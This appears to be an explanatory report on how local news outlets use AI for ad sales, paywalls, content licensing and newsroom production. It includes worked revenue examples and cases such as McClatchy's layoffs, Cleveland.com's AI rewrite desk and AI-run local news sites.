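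AI can also make advertisements. In a blind test of 1,326 weekly radio listeners, described in Radio Ink's *Borrell*, AI and human voiceovers scored almost the same for trust, energy and likability. Reactions changed sharply once listeners learned which voices were AI. A station can save on studio time by using AI voices, but it may lose some of the benefit if it tells listeners, and much more if they find out for themselves.

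After an advertising campaign, AI can turn the figures into a page that a shop owner will read. This may help revenue more than it seems, because an owner who can't tell whether the ads worked has little reason to renew. The outlet still has to check the numbers, and a clear report won't persuade an owner to renew after a bad campaign.

### Cut costs or make more pitches?

How an outlet uses the time AI saves matters a lot. Suppose a sales team is paid $35 an hour and AI saves it 20 hours a week. If the outlet cuts those hours, it saves $700 a week.

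The team could instead spend 18 of the 20 hours on six more pitches, at three hours each. If it wins one in five and each contract is worth $1,500, the extra pitches bring in an average of $1,800 a week (6 × 0.2 × $1,500). Winning all six would bring in $9,000, so the team would need to win about 8% of them to match the other option's $700.

But $1,800 is sales income, not profit. The paper has to pay commission and the cost of delivering the campaign, and the break-even rate rises quickly as those costs grow:

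| Share of each sale left after costs | Left from $1,800 | Close rate needed to match $700 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,800 | 8% |
| 60% | $1,080 | 13% |
| 40% | $720 | 19% |
| 20% | $360 | 39% |

Selling space on the newspaper's own website belongs near the top of the table because the space costs little to fill. Reselling Google ads belongs near the bottom because Google gets most of the money. At a 40% margin, winning one pitch in five is barely better than cutting the hours.

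The extra pitches will probably also do worse than the usual ones, because representatives tend to call their best prospects first. Six more pitches a week is 312 a year, and a small town may not have 312 businesses that could spend $1,500. Wills told Abu-Fadel that AI should be "a growth engine", and the example supports her where a paper has enough advertisers left to call. A paper that has already approached every business in the county would do better to save the $700, or to use the time to keep its current advertisers.

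MediaPost's *Local Digital Ad Growth Slows As Markets Mature* reports that Borrell Associates, the LMC's partner in its small-business study, expects annual growth in local digital advertising to fall below 3% by 2029, the slowest in 18 years. When the market grows that slowly, most of one outlet's gain has to come from competitors. If every seller in town uses AI to send more proposals, local businesses will get more email and each proposal will be worth less.

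AI companies are also starting to compete for local advertisers' budgets. Barrett Media's *Is AI Advertising About to Disrupt Local Media Revenue Streams?* puts local advertisers' spending at $151.6 billion in 2025, 72% of it digital, and asks how much could move to ChatGPT, which now carries advertisements. In Radio Ink's *Will AI Replace Local Radio Sellers In Five Years?* (2026), Anthony Katsur, head of the online advertising technical standards body IAB Tech Lab, guesses that it will be at least five years before AI does enough media planning to make junior sales jobs redundant. He doesn't expect AI to be good at custom campaigns or unusual placements any time soon. A station that sells sponsorship of high school football broadcasts is therefore safer than one that sells standard packages of banner advertisements.

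### NewsPassID

The LMC's main response to the weak bargaining position of small sites is NewsPassID, a shared login and advertising network. It is not an AI tool, but it affects what AI could do for advertising because it pools data from outlets too small to have enough on their own.

Websites sell much of their display advertising through automated auctions, known as programmatic advertising. As a page loads, advertisers use software to bid for the ad slot, and they usually pay more when they have information about the reader. Much of that information used to come from tracking files called third-party cookies, but browsers have restricted them. NewsPassID gives readers who sign in a random identifier that works across the participating sites. The publishers share what they learn about each reader's interests, and a national advertiser can buy space on all their sites in one purchase.

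AdExchanger's *The LMC Wants To Ensure Local News Publishers Actually Have A Post-Cookie Future* reports that five members were selling through the network early on, and that the LMC expected $1 million in sales by the end of the year. Those members' price per thousand ad views had risen by 10% to 25%. In 2021, LMC members typically got between $1.50 and $2.75 per thousand programmatic ad views. At $2 per thousand, a site with three million ad views a month would earn an extra $600 to $1,500 a month. Some of the gain may come from cutting out middlemen. A British advertisers' association found that only 51 cents of each dollar spent on programmatic advertising reached publishers.

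More recently, a test group of 20 to 25 publishers earned about $4 million in a year that the LMC attributes to the network, according to AdExchanger. That is $160,000 to $200,000 each if they shared it evenly, but it isn't all new money, because the publishers could have sold many of the same ad slots elsewhere. If they could have sold all of them elsewhere, and NewsPassID paid 10% to 25% more, the gain was between $360,000 and $800,000, or roughly $15,000 to $40,000 per publisher. The publishers also reported filling more of their slots, which would push the gain higher. Both the attribution and the price increases come from the LMC and its participants, so an independent comparison would be useful.

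NewsPassID also lets advertisers start campaigns quickly. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, a hospitality company used it to advertise emergency lodging within six hours. Calling every local site in the region would have taken much longer.

The network needs readers who sign in, and people who visit twice a year probably won't. It also sells page views, which AI search is reducing. AdExchanger reports that Apple's latest plan to stop web tracking targets the systems behind the identifiers that replaced cookies, including some that run through a publisher's own site. If the plan covers NewsPassID, the LMC could lose part of its iPhone audience, however good its advertising is.

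### Services for local businesses

Many outlets already run marketing for local firms. They could also help those firms use AI or appear in chatbots' answers, such as when someone asks for a plumber.

The LMC launched its SMB AI Benchmarking Study with Borrell on 13 October 2026 to find out what small and mid-sized businesses want. Editor and Publisher reports that the study will provide AI benchmarks for these businesses and help local media strengthen their relationships with advertisers. Results do not appear to be out yet, but Borrell's earlier, separate surveys give some idea of what to expect.

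Radio Ink reports from those surveys that between 66% and 71% of small businesses use AI, most often to create content. Far fewer use it to optimise (14%), plan (8%) or target (7%) advertising. Local outlets might be able to sell help with those tasks, but a business that writes its own Facebook posts with ChatGPT may have stopped paying someone else to write them, and LMC members report that agency services are doing less well.

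AI also makes these services harder to price. In Borrell's newer data, 58% of local advertisers worry about paying full human rates for AI-generated work, and 35% are concerned that a vendor is using AI instead of doing the work itself, up from 18% a year earlier. Suppose an outlet charges a plumber $600 a month for marketing that takes eight hours of labor at $35 an hour. The outlet keeps $320 after labor costs, or $460 if AI halves the hours. But if the plumber finds out and gets a 25% discount, the outlet keeps only $310, which is $10 less than before it used AI.

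Hiding the use of AI from advertisers is a poor way to protect the margin, because just over half of them are comfortable with AI if the vendor discloses it. Another 17% are completely comfortable, and 10% oppose it outright. An outlet could avoid arguing over the margin by charging for a result, such as a working website or a month of advertisements, rather than by the hour. It would also have to show that somebody checks the work, because 71% of advertisers worry about errors.

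### Helping firms appear in AI answers

The newer service is sold under names like "AI visibility". The seller typically makes sure that a business's website and directory listings state clearly what the business does, where and when, so that a chatbot can find and repeat the information. The service's value depends on how many customers use chatbots to choose a business such as a plumber, and the figures for this differ.

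The marketing software company SOCi found that the share of Americans using AI to find local businesses rose from 9% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, though most don't yet trust it, according to Action News Jax's *Americans are using AI to find local businesses* (2026). BrightLocal, which sells search marketing tools, found that customers still do most of their local searches on Google. Near Media's *EP 282- Small Businesses Think Google Doesn't Matter. Their Customers Disagree* (2026) reports that business owners rank Google only fifth and are confident that AI systems can find them. In the Borrell data, 73% of local advertisers noticed no change in their customers' behaviour.

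These findings can all be true, since someone who asked ChatGPT for a restaurant once in the past year may still use Google every week. They are mildly discouraging for a sales team, because owners who think they already appear in AI answers won't pay to appear there, and those who haven't seen customers change their habits may feel no urgency.

If a study by Local SEO Data (2026) is correct, some owners are wrong to be confident. The company ran 1,120 searches for seven kinds of service in 13 American cities. Of the businesses in Google's usual box of local listings, 28.5% were missing from AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for the same query. Adding "near me" could also change whether businesses appeared. Local SEO Data works in search marketing, so it has a reason to make the problem look large, and it announced the result in a press release.

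A firm named Rambunctious Rhino offers to do this work for newspapers, which resell it under their own names. In Editor and Publisher's *Are your advertisers missing from AI answers?*, the firm's chief operating officer says that one medical supply client's AI citations rose 37% in a month. That could be a rise from 27 citations to 37. The firm chose this one client as its example, there is no similar business to compare it with, and more citations don't necessarily bring in more customers. Chatbots' answers also vary, so some clients' citations will rise in a given month whatever the firm does.

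A chain could test the service cheaply by drawing up 50 questions that customers might ask and finding 40 willing firms. A random 20 would get the service first, and the other 20 would get it three months later. Each firm would record how new customers found it, which would show whether the mentions led to any work.

Selling AI training is less promising. With support from Google's philanthropy, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has launched free AI courses and aims to reach 40,000 small businesses. An outlet would therefore have trouble charging for an introduction to ChatGPT, though it can still sell help with a particular problem, such as organizing a florist's orders.

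### Subscriptions

A traditional metered paywall gives every reader the same number of free articles. An AI-based paywall uses a propensity model to decide whether to ask a reader for money now, offer a discount or leave the article open.

Suppose a site shows three advertisements per page and earns $5 per thousand views of each, or 1.5 cents per page view. Suppose also that a reader who hits the paywall either subscribes for $120 a year or leaves, and would otherwise have read ten more pages. The paywall risks 15 cents of advertising for a chance at $120, so it makes money if more than about one reader in 800 subscribes. A resident who has read six stories about the school board is much more likely than that to subscribe. A football fan in another state who followed a link probably isn't, so the software should let him read and show him the advertisements.

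The example leaves out readers who would have joined the newsletter and subscribed later. A paywall that appears too early may drive them away, and software that counts only this week's subscriptions won't count that loss.

Grant reports that Georges Media Group, whose papers include The Times-Picayune in New Orleans, uses a tool to analyse which types of story, published at what times, turn readers into subscribers. An editor could use the results to decide which stories to put behind the paywall. The Daily Mail, a national British paper with far more data than any local outlet, has an AI paywall that responds to readers' behaviour, according to a note in Digiday's *News/Media Alliance signs AI licensing deal to unlock recurring RAG revenue*. Neither account gives the number of subscriptions gained.

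USA Today Co., which owns USA Today and a large chain of local papers, does publish results, though it isn't clear that AI affected them. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, its digital-only subscriptions brought in $45.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, 6.2% more than a year earlier, while revenue per subscriber rose 42.7% to $10.30. If both figures cover the same subscribers, the number of subscribers must have fallen by about 26% (1.062 ÷ 1.427 = 0.744).

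The company therefore earned a little more from 26% fewer subscribers. If it had lost 30%, the higher prices would have gained it nothing. Software that predicts who will accept a price rise could help publishers lose fewer subscribers by letting them raise prices only for the readers most likely to stay. But those are also the most loyal readers, and in a small town they will soon hear that a neighbour pays half as much.

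To find out whether an AI paywall works, an outlet would need to keep a random group of readers on the old meter for most of a year. A shorter trial would count people who took a $1 introductory offer but wouldn't show how many of them left when the full price began.

### Content licensing

Wills told Abu-Fadel that "efficiency savings cannot fund a newsroom" if AI search sharply reduces its traffic. The LMC therefore also wants AI companies to pay for its members' articles. It plans to negotiate collectively on the members' behalf, but it has not named a buyer or a price.

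An AI company can use an article to train a model or look it up to answer a question. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) argues that publishers' opportunity to make money is in answers, because courts may yet decide that AI companies can train on articles without paying. In The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the Justice Department has told the court that training on publishers' articles is fair use. The department conceded that an output which reconstructs a copyrighted work "may not be transformative", which gives publishers a better case over answers than over training.

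The large newspaper companies already earn money from AI licensing. Digiday's *USA Today Co.’s AI licensing deals drive ‘notable’ revenue in Q1* reports that licensing helped the company in a quarter when its digital advertising revenue fell by 3%. The income is uneven, though, and the company's finance chief expected less of it in the following quarter.

Apple is the newest buyer. On 30 November 2026 it announced agreements to use news in Siri AI, the new version of its assistant. Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* counts more than 20 organisations, including the Associated Press, the BBC, Hearst and the Canadian chain Postmedia. The four American local papers Apple gives as examples, The Arizona Republic, The Detroit News, The Indianapolis Star and The Tennessean, are all owned by USA Today Co. Apple says it will add more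 regional publishers.

Its announcement gives no payment terms. *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers* (Scire, 2026) notes that Apple will reportedly pay publishers according to how much it uses their content. Engadget's *Apple is reportedly turning to publishers for help with Siri AI* says that OpenAI and most other large AI companies have offered guaranteed fees. Payment by use is riskier for publishers. MacRumors (2026) reports that Apple had discussed a nine-figure budget. The public doesn't know how much Apple will pay per use, what counts as a use, or whether any publisher has a guaranteed minimum.

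Apple also promises links to the sources behind each answer. When Scire asked Siri about news around Boston on the day of the announcement, it linked only to the homepages of The Boston Globe and two television stations, none of which is on Apple's initial list. It gave no links for the three stories it named as the weekend's top news. This was one reporter's test of a beta version, but it suggests that publishers shouldn't yet count on Siri to send them readers.

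### Why small outlets have little bargaining power

A newspaper can get a better price from an AI company only if refusing the deal would hurt the company. A chatbot gets noticeably worse without articles from The New York Times, but hardly anyone will notice if a weekly with 3,000 readers withholds its articles, so the AI company doesn't need to negotiate with it. Digiday reports that only a small percentage of publishers have the bargaining power to get deals with the big AI companies.

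Pachal cites the media analyst Brian Morrissey's view that most content isn't unique enough to command a price, because an AI system needs only one good enchilada recipe. Local news is an exception, because often only one reporter covers a council meeting. But few people outside the town ask about it, so a payment based on use would still be small. If an AI company shared out $100 million a year and a local paper supplied one in every 100,000 of the articles the company used, the paper would get $1,000, which might not cover the legal fee for reviewing the contract.

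The hypothetical site that lost 24,000 search visits a month would lose $720 a month in advertising revenue, or $8,640 a year, assuming two pages per visit and the rates above. To replace that revenue, the site would have to supply about one in every 12,000 articles used.

Refusing is also difficult in practice. Pachal describes a business worth an estimated $1 billion in which companies scrape websites and resell the data, with very little of the money reaching newsrooms. A company that sells bot protection, and so benefits from concern about scraping, reports that scraping rose by 185% in a year. According to PPC Land, USA Today Co.'s chief executive has given a rough timetable for blocking Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages. A small paper that did this could disappear from Google Search and lose its remaining search visitors.

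### Can they do better together?

Collective deals reduce the cost of negotiating, even when they don't raise the price. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group with 2,200 publisher members, has written a standard contract with the AI company Bria that each member can choose to sign. Bria supplies articles to businesses with internal AI systems that look up information, such as a bank's assistant that summarises market news. The alliance has a similar arrangement with ProRata, which runs an AI search engine.

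In November 2026, Yahoo became the first company to license articles through another collective scheme. According to an explanation of the payments quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), using an article to check a fact may earn less than displaying detailed election results with credit to the Associated Press. A local paper could benefit from this on election night, when it may be the only source for the school board race, provided the AI product names it.

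| Arrangement | How publishers earn | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Reportedly by use | Price, definition of use, any guaranteed minimum |
| News/Media Alliance with Bria | Half the revenue, divided by use | Bria's clients and the detailed terms |
| News/Media Alliance with ProRata | Half of the search engine's revenue, divided by use | What a typical local paper receives |
| Scheme licensed by Yahoo | By amount of use and whether the answer gives credit | What Yahoo pays |
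| LMC's planned negotiations | Not yet settled | Buyers, price and how members would share it |

Even a half share won't pay a reporter when the total revenue is very small. Publishers also depend on the AI company's own software to work out whose articles contributed to an answer, and a local paper has no easy way to check the result. An LMC agreement would be worth more if it included the right to an independent audit.

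The LMC's advantage is size. In its February release, it put its members' combined audience at 200 million visitors a month. USA Today Co., which has sold licences, reported 158 million for the second quarter of 2026. But the LMC's total may count people more than once if they read several members' sites, and the LMC has to persuade more than 150 companies, whereas USA Today Co. can sign for all its papers. Some of the LMC's biggest members may prefer to make their own deals, which would leave the smaller ones with less to offer. Members might also face antitrust questions if they jointly demanded a price.

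The timing is also uncertain. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026), a column from late October, suggested that the big licensing deals were slowing down. Apple's agreements came a month later, so at least one large buyer is still in the market.

The fees that cable companies pay to carry television stations' signals are a hopeful precedent for AI licensing. Radio Ink reports that these fees and content licensing now bring in more than half of the television industry's revenue. Katsur calls AI licensing "the new retrans for digital", after the trade's name for the fees. But American law lets a station forbid a cable company to carry its signal, and viewers complain when a football game disappears. Local publishers don't yet have such a clear right against AI companies, and an AI assistant can still answer most of its users' questions without the county paper.

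## Does AI adoption pay for more reporting or replace it?

AI has helped some newsrooms do more reporting, but owners don't have to spend the savings that way. Cleveland.com uses AI to write up reporters' notes and says this gives reporters an extra day a week in the field. The newspaper chain McClatchy is rebuilding itself around AI, and in September 2026 it laid off more than 90 journalists and other media workers. Falling revenue probably explains most of those layoffs, though AI may have made them easier.

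### Who gets the savings?

Wills told Abu-Fadel that AI should take over routine preparation, research and analysis, leaving staff more time for investigative reporting and for services that an outlet otherwise couldn't afford. Before outlets buy AI to cut staff or speed up repetitive tasks, she advises them to plan how they will use the time it saves. Ideally, she said, publishers would earn more and reinvest the extra money in their staff.

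But cutting staff pays off sooner. The hypothetical newspaper that saved 11 hours a week on council meetings could use them to cover the school board, or it could cut them from the payroll and, at $30 an hour, save $330 a week immediately. School board stories might bring in subscribers, but slowly, and the publisher would have trouble proving that the stories were the reason. An owner with a loan payment due may well cut the hours instead.

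Many reporters expect AI to replace reporting. In *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026), the journalists' union The NewsGuild-CWA accuses McClatchy of focusing on replacing skilled employees' work with AI when it should be finding better uses for those employees.

### McClatchy's AI articles

McClatchy, an LMC member, has 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, according to Keierleber's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (2026). The hedge fund Chatham Asset Management has owned it since 2020. Early in 2026, McClatchy introduced a "content scaling agent", which turns a reporter's finished story into summaries and other versions. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* quotes the company's guide, which compares the tool to a word processor and requires a person to review its output.

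The tool wrote four of the company's top five articles in April, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. Yet digital subscriptions had begun to fall. At the rates in the earlier paywall example, a page view earns 1.5 cents and a subscription $120 a year. An AI article with 100,000 views would bring in $1,500, about as much as 13 subscribers pay in a year.

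The tool was also a poor way to free up time for reporting, because it gave reporters more articles to check. For example, a reporter at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania had written that a military museum would stay closed for renovation until the following year. Before Memorial Day weekend, the AI turned this into another article for potential visitors, saying that the museum was still closed.

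Some errors got through anyway. Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI-written article with a mistake that the original reporters missed. Somebody later removed the line without publishing a correction, although Greg Farmer, McClatchy's head of local news, said journalists had reviewed the article and confirmed it was factual. The Stranger reports that union members in Washington State checked dozens of AI-written lists of stories and found errors in many. One list confused Point Ruston, a waterfront development, with the city of Ruston.

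More than 30 journalists at The Sacramento Bee refused to put their names on AI versions of their work, according to The Washington Times (2026). In July, unions in Washington and Idaho won a contract that bars McClatchy from using AI to replace staff. The Sacramento contract says that AI can't directly lead to layoffs, but Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* quotes the Bee's Ariane Lange as saying that "directly" leaves a lot of wiggle room. Clauses like these still allow a company to lay people off when revenue falls.

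### The September layoffs

On 10 September 2026 McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised workers at 17 publications. The NewsGuild-CWA says on its website that this was about 40% of its McClatchy members, but Noveck (2026), in *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*, reports that the union put the share at about 30%. Mills Rodrigo (2026) points out in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that neither figure includes editors or any cuts at the 13 papers without a union.

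| Newspaper | Jobs cut | What went with them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho Statesman | 10 of 18 reporters and 3 of 4 editors | More than half the newsroom, which now has nine people | Mills Rodrigo |
| Miami Herald and El Nuevo Herald | 28 people, plus 4 frozen positions | The city hall reporter and every writer at the Spanish-language paper | Noveck |
| Four papers in Washington State | 7 reporters | Tacoma's only dedicated coverage of city hall, county government and schools | The NewsGuild-CWA |
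| Centre Daily Times | 3 of 5 news reporters | The reporters for schools, Penn State and most local governments | The NewsGuild-CWA |

Farmer gave the company's reasons in a memo to staff. He wrote that McClatchy had kept up its spending on local reporters for five years because it believed this would strengthen its business. It had then "measured the results" and concluded that it could not keep investing "where subscriber interest does not support the investment". *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) reports that the company found consumer revenue had fallen by 41% while the cost of local news stayed flat.

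Those results show that keeping reporters didn't stop revenue from falling, but not how much further it would have fallen without those reporters. McClatchy would have had to cut some newsrooms, leave similar ones alone, and compare subscriptions to find out. The layoffs may reduce revenue further, since a resident of Tacoma now has less reason to subscribe.

Staff doubt that a local paper can work this way. Kristine Sherred, a reporter who chairs the Washington State NewsGuild, told Mills Rodrigo that her colleagues were "utterly confused" about how to continue without city hall coverage. Lange found it hard to see the loss of Miami's city hall reporter as anything but a move away from journalism.

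### Project Catalyst

McClatchy executives told employees at a virtual town hall on 6 November that the local journalism the company had long relied on was no longer a viable business. Keierleber, who obtained a recording, reports that the company had lost 17% of its paid digital subscribers and 39% of its unique visitors in a year.

They responded with Project Catalyst, which would build AI agents into daily work and automate "non-core as well as core functions". Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said it would also provide cash to keep the company in business. Four new websites carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content about true crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sport. Executives said little about local news, and Sherred wondered why they had invited journalists.

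The chief executive, Tony Hunter, argued that trusted local brands were still an advantage and that the market would keep rewarding credible content. The finance chief, Joe Settineri, said more bluntly that debt payments already took much of the company's profit and that a borrower who doesn't pay down a house loan will "lose the house". *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports his remarks and also reports that McClatchy uses AI to identify subscribers who may cancel, forecast revenue and find advertisers.

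The LMC calls those uses of AI "untapped". A company can therefore follow the LMC's advice about revenue and still cut its newsroom, particularly if lenders have first claim on the money.

### Did AI cause the layoffs?

Reporters can lose their jobs because of AI when software does their work, when AI search takes away the visitors who bring in revenue, or when a company spends money on AI that it could have spent on them.

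There is little evidence that software took over the work at McClatchy. The content scaling agent rewrites stories that somebody has already reported, so it can't replace a reporter who covers Tacoma's council meetings. An anonymous person close to the decision told The New York Times that the layoffs were not about AI. But months earlier, executives had warned reluctant journalists to embrace AI-written articles or see their jobs disappear, according to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*.

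A company also doesn't need to replace a city hall reporter if it has decided to publish less about city hall. It can use AI to fill the space cheaply with something else. The detection company Originality.ai estimates that AI wrote up to 20% of the articles in McClatchy papers in recent months, though AI detection tools are imprecise.

Lost revenue is a stronger explanation for the layoffs. What's New in Publishing reports that executives put the year's fall in revenue at $34 million. If each of the 90 jobs cost $80,000 a year, the layoffs would save $7.2 million, about a fifth of that. A company with heavy debts could easily have made such cuts without any AI tools. AI search probably caused some of the fall in visitors, and so some of the lost revenue, but the company hasn't published figures that would separate its effect from other causes.

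McClatchy told the Idaho union that the layoffs weren't due to an inability to pay wages, which seems to contradict this. But American employers have a legal reason to avoid saying they can't pay, since a company that says so in bargaining may have to show the union its financial records. McClatchy may also be able to afford a reporter's salary and still believe that the reporter brings in less than that. Nobody outside the company knows how much it spends on AI, so outsiders can't say how many jobs that money would have saved.

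### Newsrooms that put the time into reporting

Cleveland.com and The Plain Dealer, which share a newsroom, created a job for an "AI rewrite specialist," who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn reporters' notes into articles and then checks the facts. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have an extra day to report. One of them, Hannah Drown, spent time at kitchen tables in rural Lorain County with people who feared losing their farmland to industry.

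If each reporter who uses the desk gains a full day a week, five reporters together gain a working week, enough to offset the specialist's time. The estimate of a full day comes from Leila Atassi, the editor who supervises the desk and naturally wants it to succeed. She also says that none of the AI's errors have reached publication. Chris Quinn, the newsroom's editor, says he doesn't intend to reduce the number of journalists, but the newsroom hasn't published a headcount from before and after.

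Quinn's decision not to ask for more stories probably matters as much as the software. The newsroom had earlier tried AI tools that searched for story ideas and helped with first drafts, but they turned up more stories than anyone expected, and reporters spent more time typing than ever. McClatchy's content scaling agent has a similar problem, because a reporter or editor has to check each extra version.

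Some broadcasters make the same case for AI as Wills. In Radio Ink's *AI Won't Kill Local Media; It Might Just Save It* (2026), William Pollack argues that AI can handle a station's routine tasks so its staff can spend more time serving their communities. This is plausible for a small station where the morning host also schedules the ads and edits the audio. If AI saves her an hour a day, she could spend it interviewing the mayor, but the owner could equally give her a second station to run. At Scripps, the new way of working came with job cuts.

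### Local news sites run mostly by AI

Some new sites start with hardly any reporters. Paul Allen, a co-founder of the genealogy site Ancestry.com, started Citizen Portal in 2023 to collect transcripts of public meetings and turn them into short AI summaries. In October 2026 he added Daily News, which lets people run a local news site of articles based on that material. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a site's human editor, if it has one, can make as many or as few of the decisions as they like. AI also does the marketing and approaches local businesses for advertising. The bylines name a "business desk" or "profiles desk" instead of a reporter.

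An editor pays Daily News at least $299 a month. Once subscriptions have covered the fee, the company takes half of any further revenue. A site with 350 subscribers who each pay $5 a month would take in $1,750, and the editor would keep about $725. That is roughly $5 an hour for someone who works five hours a day. The platform is cheap compared with a newsroom, but this editor would have nothing left to pay a reporter.

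The figure of 350 subscribers comes from a real site, South Shore News, which uses AI to cover local government meetings in 19 communities near Boston. *How AI-generated local news coverage undermines those who are trying to do* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes the site's claim that AI lets it cover more towns and meetings than a traditional newsroom of its size could. That is probably true, but its founder, Justin Evans, sits on the governing board of one town, Whitman, so he has a conflict of interest whenever his site covers the board. A human-written rival, Nick Puleo's Times, gets 156,000 page views a month. At 1.5 cents per view, it would earn $2,340 a month, which wouldn't pay for a full-time reporter either.

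Meeting transcripts contain what officials say in public, but not what a contractor told a councillor on the phone or why a resident stopped attending. AI can also misjudge what matters. A journalist at Detroit one million found a Citizen Portal story with a headline about a city council meeting that "erupts", but the story described a trivial argument during public comment.

Other sites have made worse mistakes:

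- Nota News ran 11 local sites that were meant to serve areas without enough coverage. Its chief executive said that staff wrote and fact-checked every story, according to Axios' *AI-powered news sites launch in Henrico and Chesterfield* (2026). Within days the company closed the network, after Axios and Poynter (2026) alerted it to text and photographs copied from local outlets. Poynter reports dozens of cases of plagiarism and two part-time editors.
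- Prism News, which publishes AI-written stories without human input, wrongly linked a death to a flood. The victim had died in a different one, according to Straight Arrow's *When AI reports the news, facts don’t always get in the way*.

Nota's failure is the more worrying of the two for local journalism. An AI site that copies from the local paper competes with it for readers and advertisers while relying on it for facts, and loses that source if the paper closes.

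Some publishers reduce the risk by avoiding difficult subjects. Redazione Zero, the Italian site that bans crime and court reporting, also bans medical advice and dosages, Kahn reports. The developer of another all-AI site told Nieman Lab that he didn't want crime, politics "or even city council stuff", according to Futurism. These rules prevent harmful errors, but they also exclude much of the reporting a town needs from a newspaper.

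About 30 newsrooms worldwide are built around AI agents, and the better ones use people where mistakes would matter most. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, reports that Croatia's Moj Kraj scores about 100 drafts a day and rejects at least 70 of them. At Montreal's Journal Métro, the editor-in-chief is the only human employee and verifies every draft. Tucson Daily Brief, which doesn't yet make a profit, publishes routine items automatically but has a person review town hall stories. Its founder considers the drafts of those stories about 90% ready. Redazione Zero has published four corrections, but nobody has independently checked the accuracy of any of these outlets, so the low count may only mean that few readers complained.

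AI news harms reporting least in communities that never had a reporter. Patch, a network of local news sites, produces AI newsletters for 14,000 American communities and has nearly a million subscribers, according to Columbia Journalism Review (2026). That is about 70 subscribers per community, too few to support a journalist in each.

However, *AI 'newsroom' coming to your town in Colorado?* (Hutchins, 2026) found that Daily News is also seeking editors in towns that have newspapers, including Aurora, home of the Aurora Sentinel, and Ouray, home of the Ouray County Plaindealer. Tim Regan-Porter, who runs the Colorado Press Association, thinks a clearly labelled digest of meetings could help a community with very little coverage. But he worries it could also persuade residents that they already have enough news, making it harder to raise money for a reporter. Allen offers not to compete with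 papers that pay for his technology, but Erin McIntyre, a co-owner of the Plaindealer, says she can't see how a legitimate outlet could accept.

### What data would show where the saved hours go?

An outlet could publish figures for staffing, original stories and corrections for the year before and the year after it adopted AI. Each measure needs a careful definition. Staffing, for example, should mean reporters on the payroll, because a company can count vacancies as positions. McClatchy said earlier in 2026 that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year before, but its September layoffs erased that increase if at least half of the people laid off were reporters.

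A story should count as original only if it contains something that a journalist found out by interviewing people, attending an event or examining records. Otherwise ten AI versions of one article would count as ten original stories. The count of corrections should include errors that the outlet fixes without announcing them, and outsiders should check a random sample of articles, because an outlet that never admits a mistake would otherwise have the best record.

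The outlet also needs a comparison, because local newsrooms are shrinking with or without AI. The invented figures below compare two groups of similar papers:

| Measure | AI adopters, before and after | Other papers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | 100 → 92 | 100 → 85 |
| Original stories per month | 800 → 800 | 800 → 680 |
| Errors per 1,000 stories checked | 20 → 30 | 20 → 20 |

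The first group adopted AI and cut eight reporters, while the other papers cut 15, so AI may have saved seven jobs and 120 stories a month while adding errors. A union could truthfully cite the first group's cuts alone, but that would leave out the jobs AI may have saved. The comparison would be fairer if a chain chose at random which of its papers got the tools first, because papers that volunteer may be in better financial health.

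Cleveland.com says its reporters publish as much as before but spend more time on reporting, a benefit that story counts would miss. To measure this change, reporters could log their hours for two weeks before they start using a tool and again six months later, with separate entries for interviews, meetings, writing and checking AI drafts.
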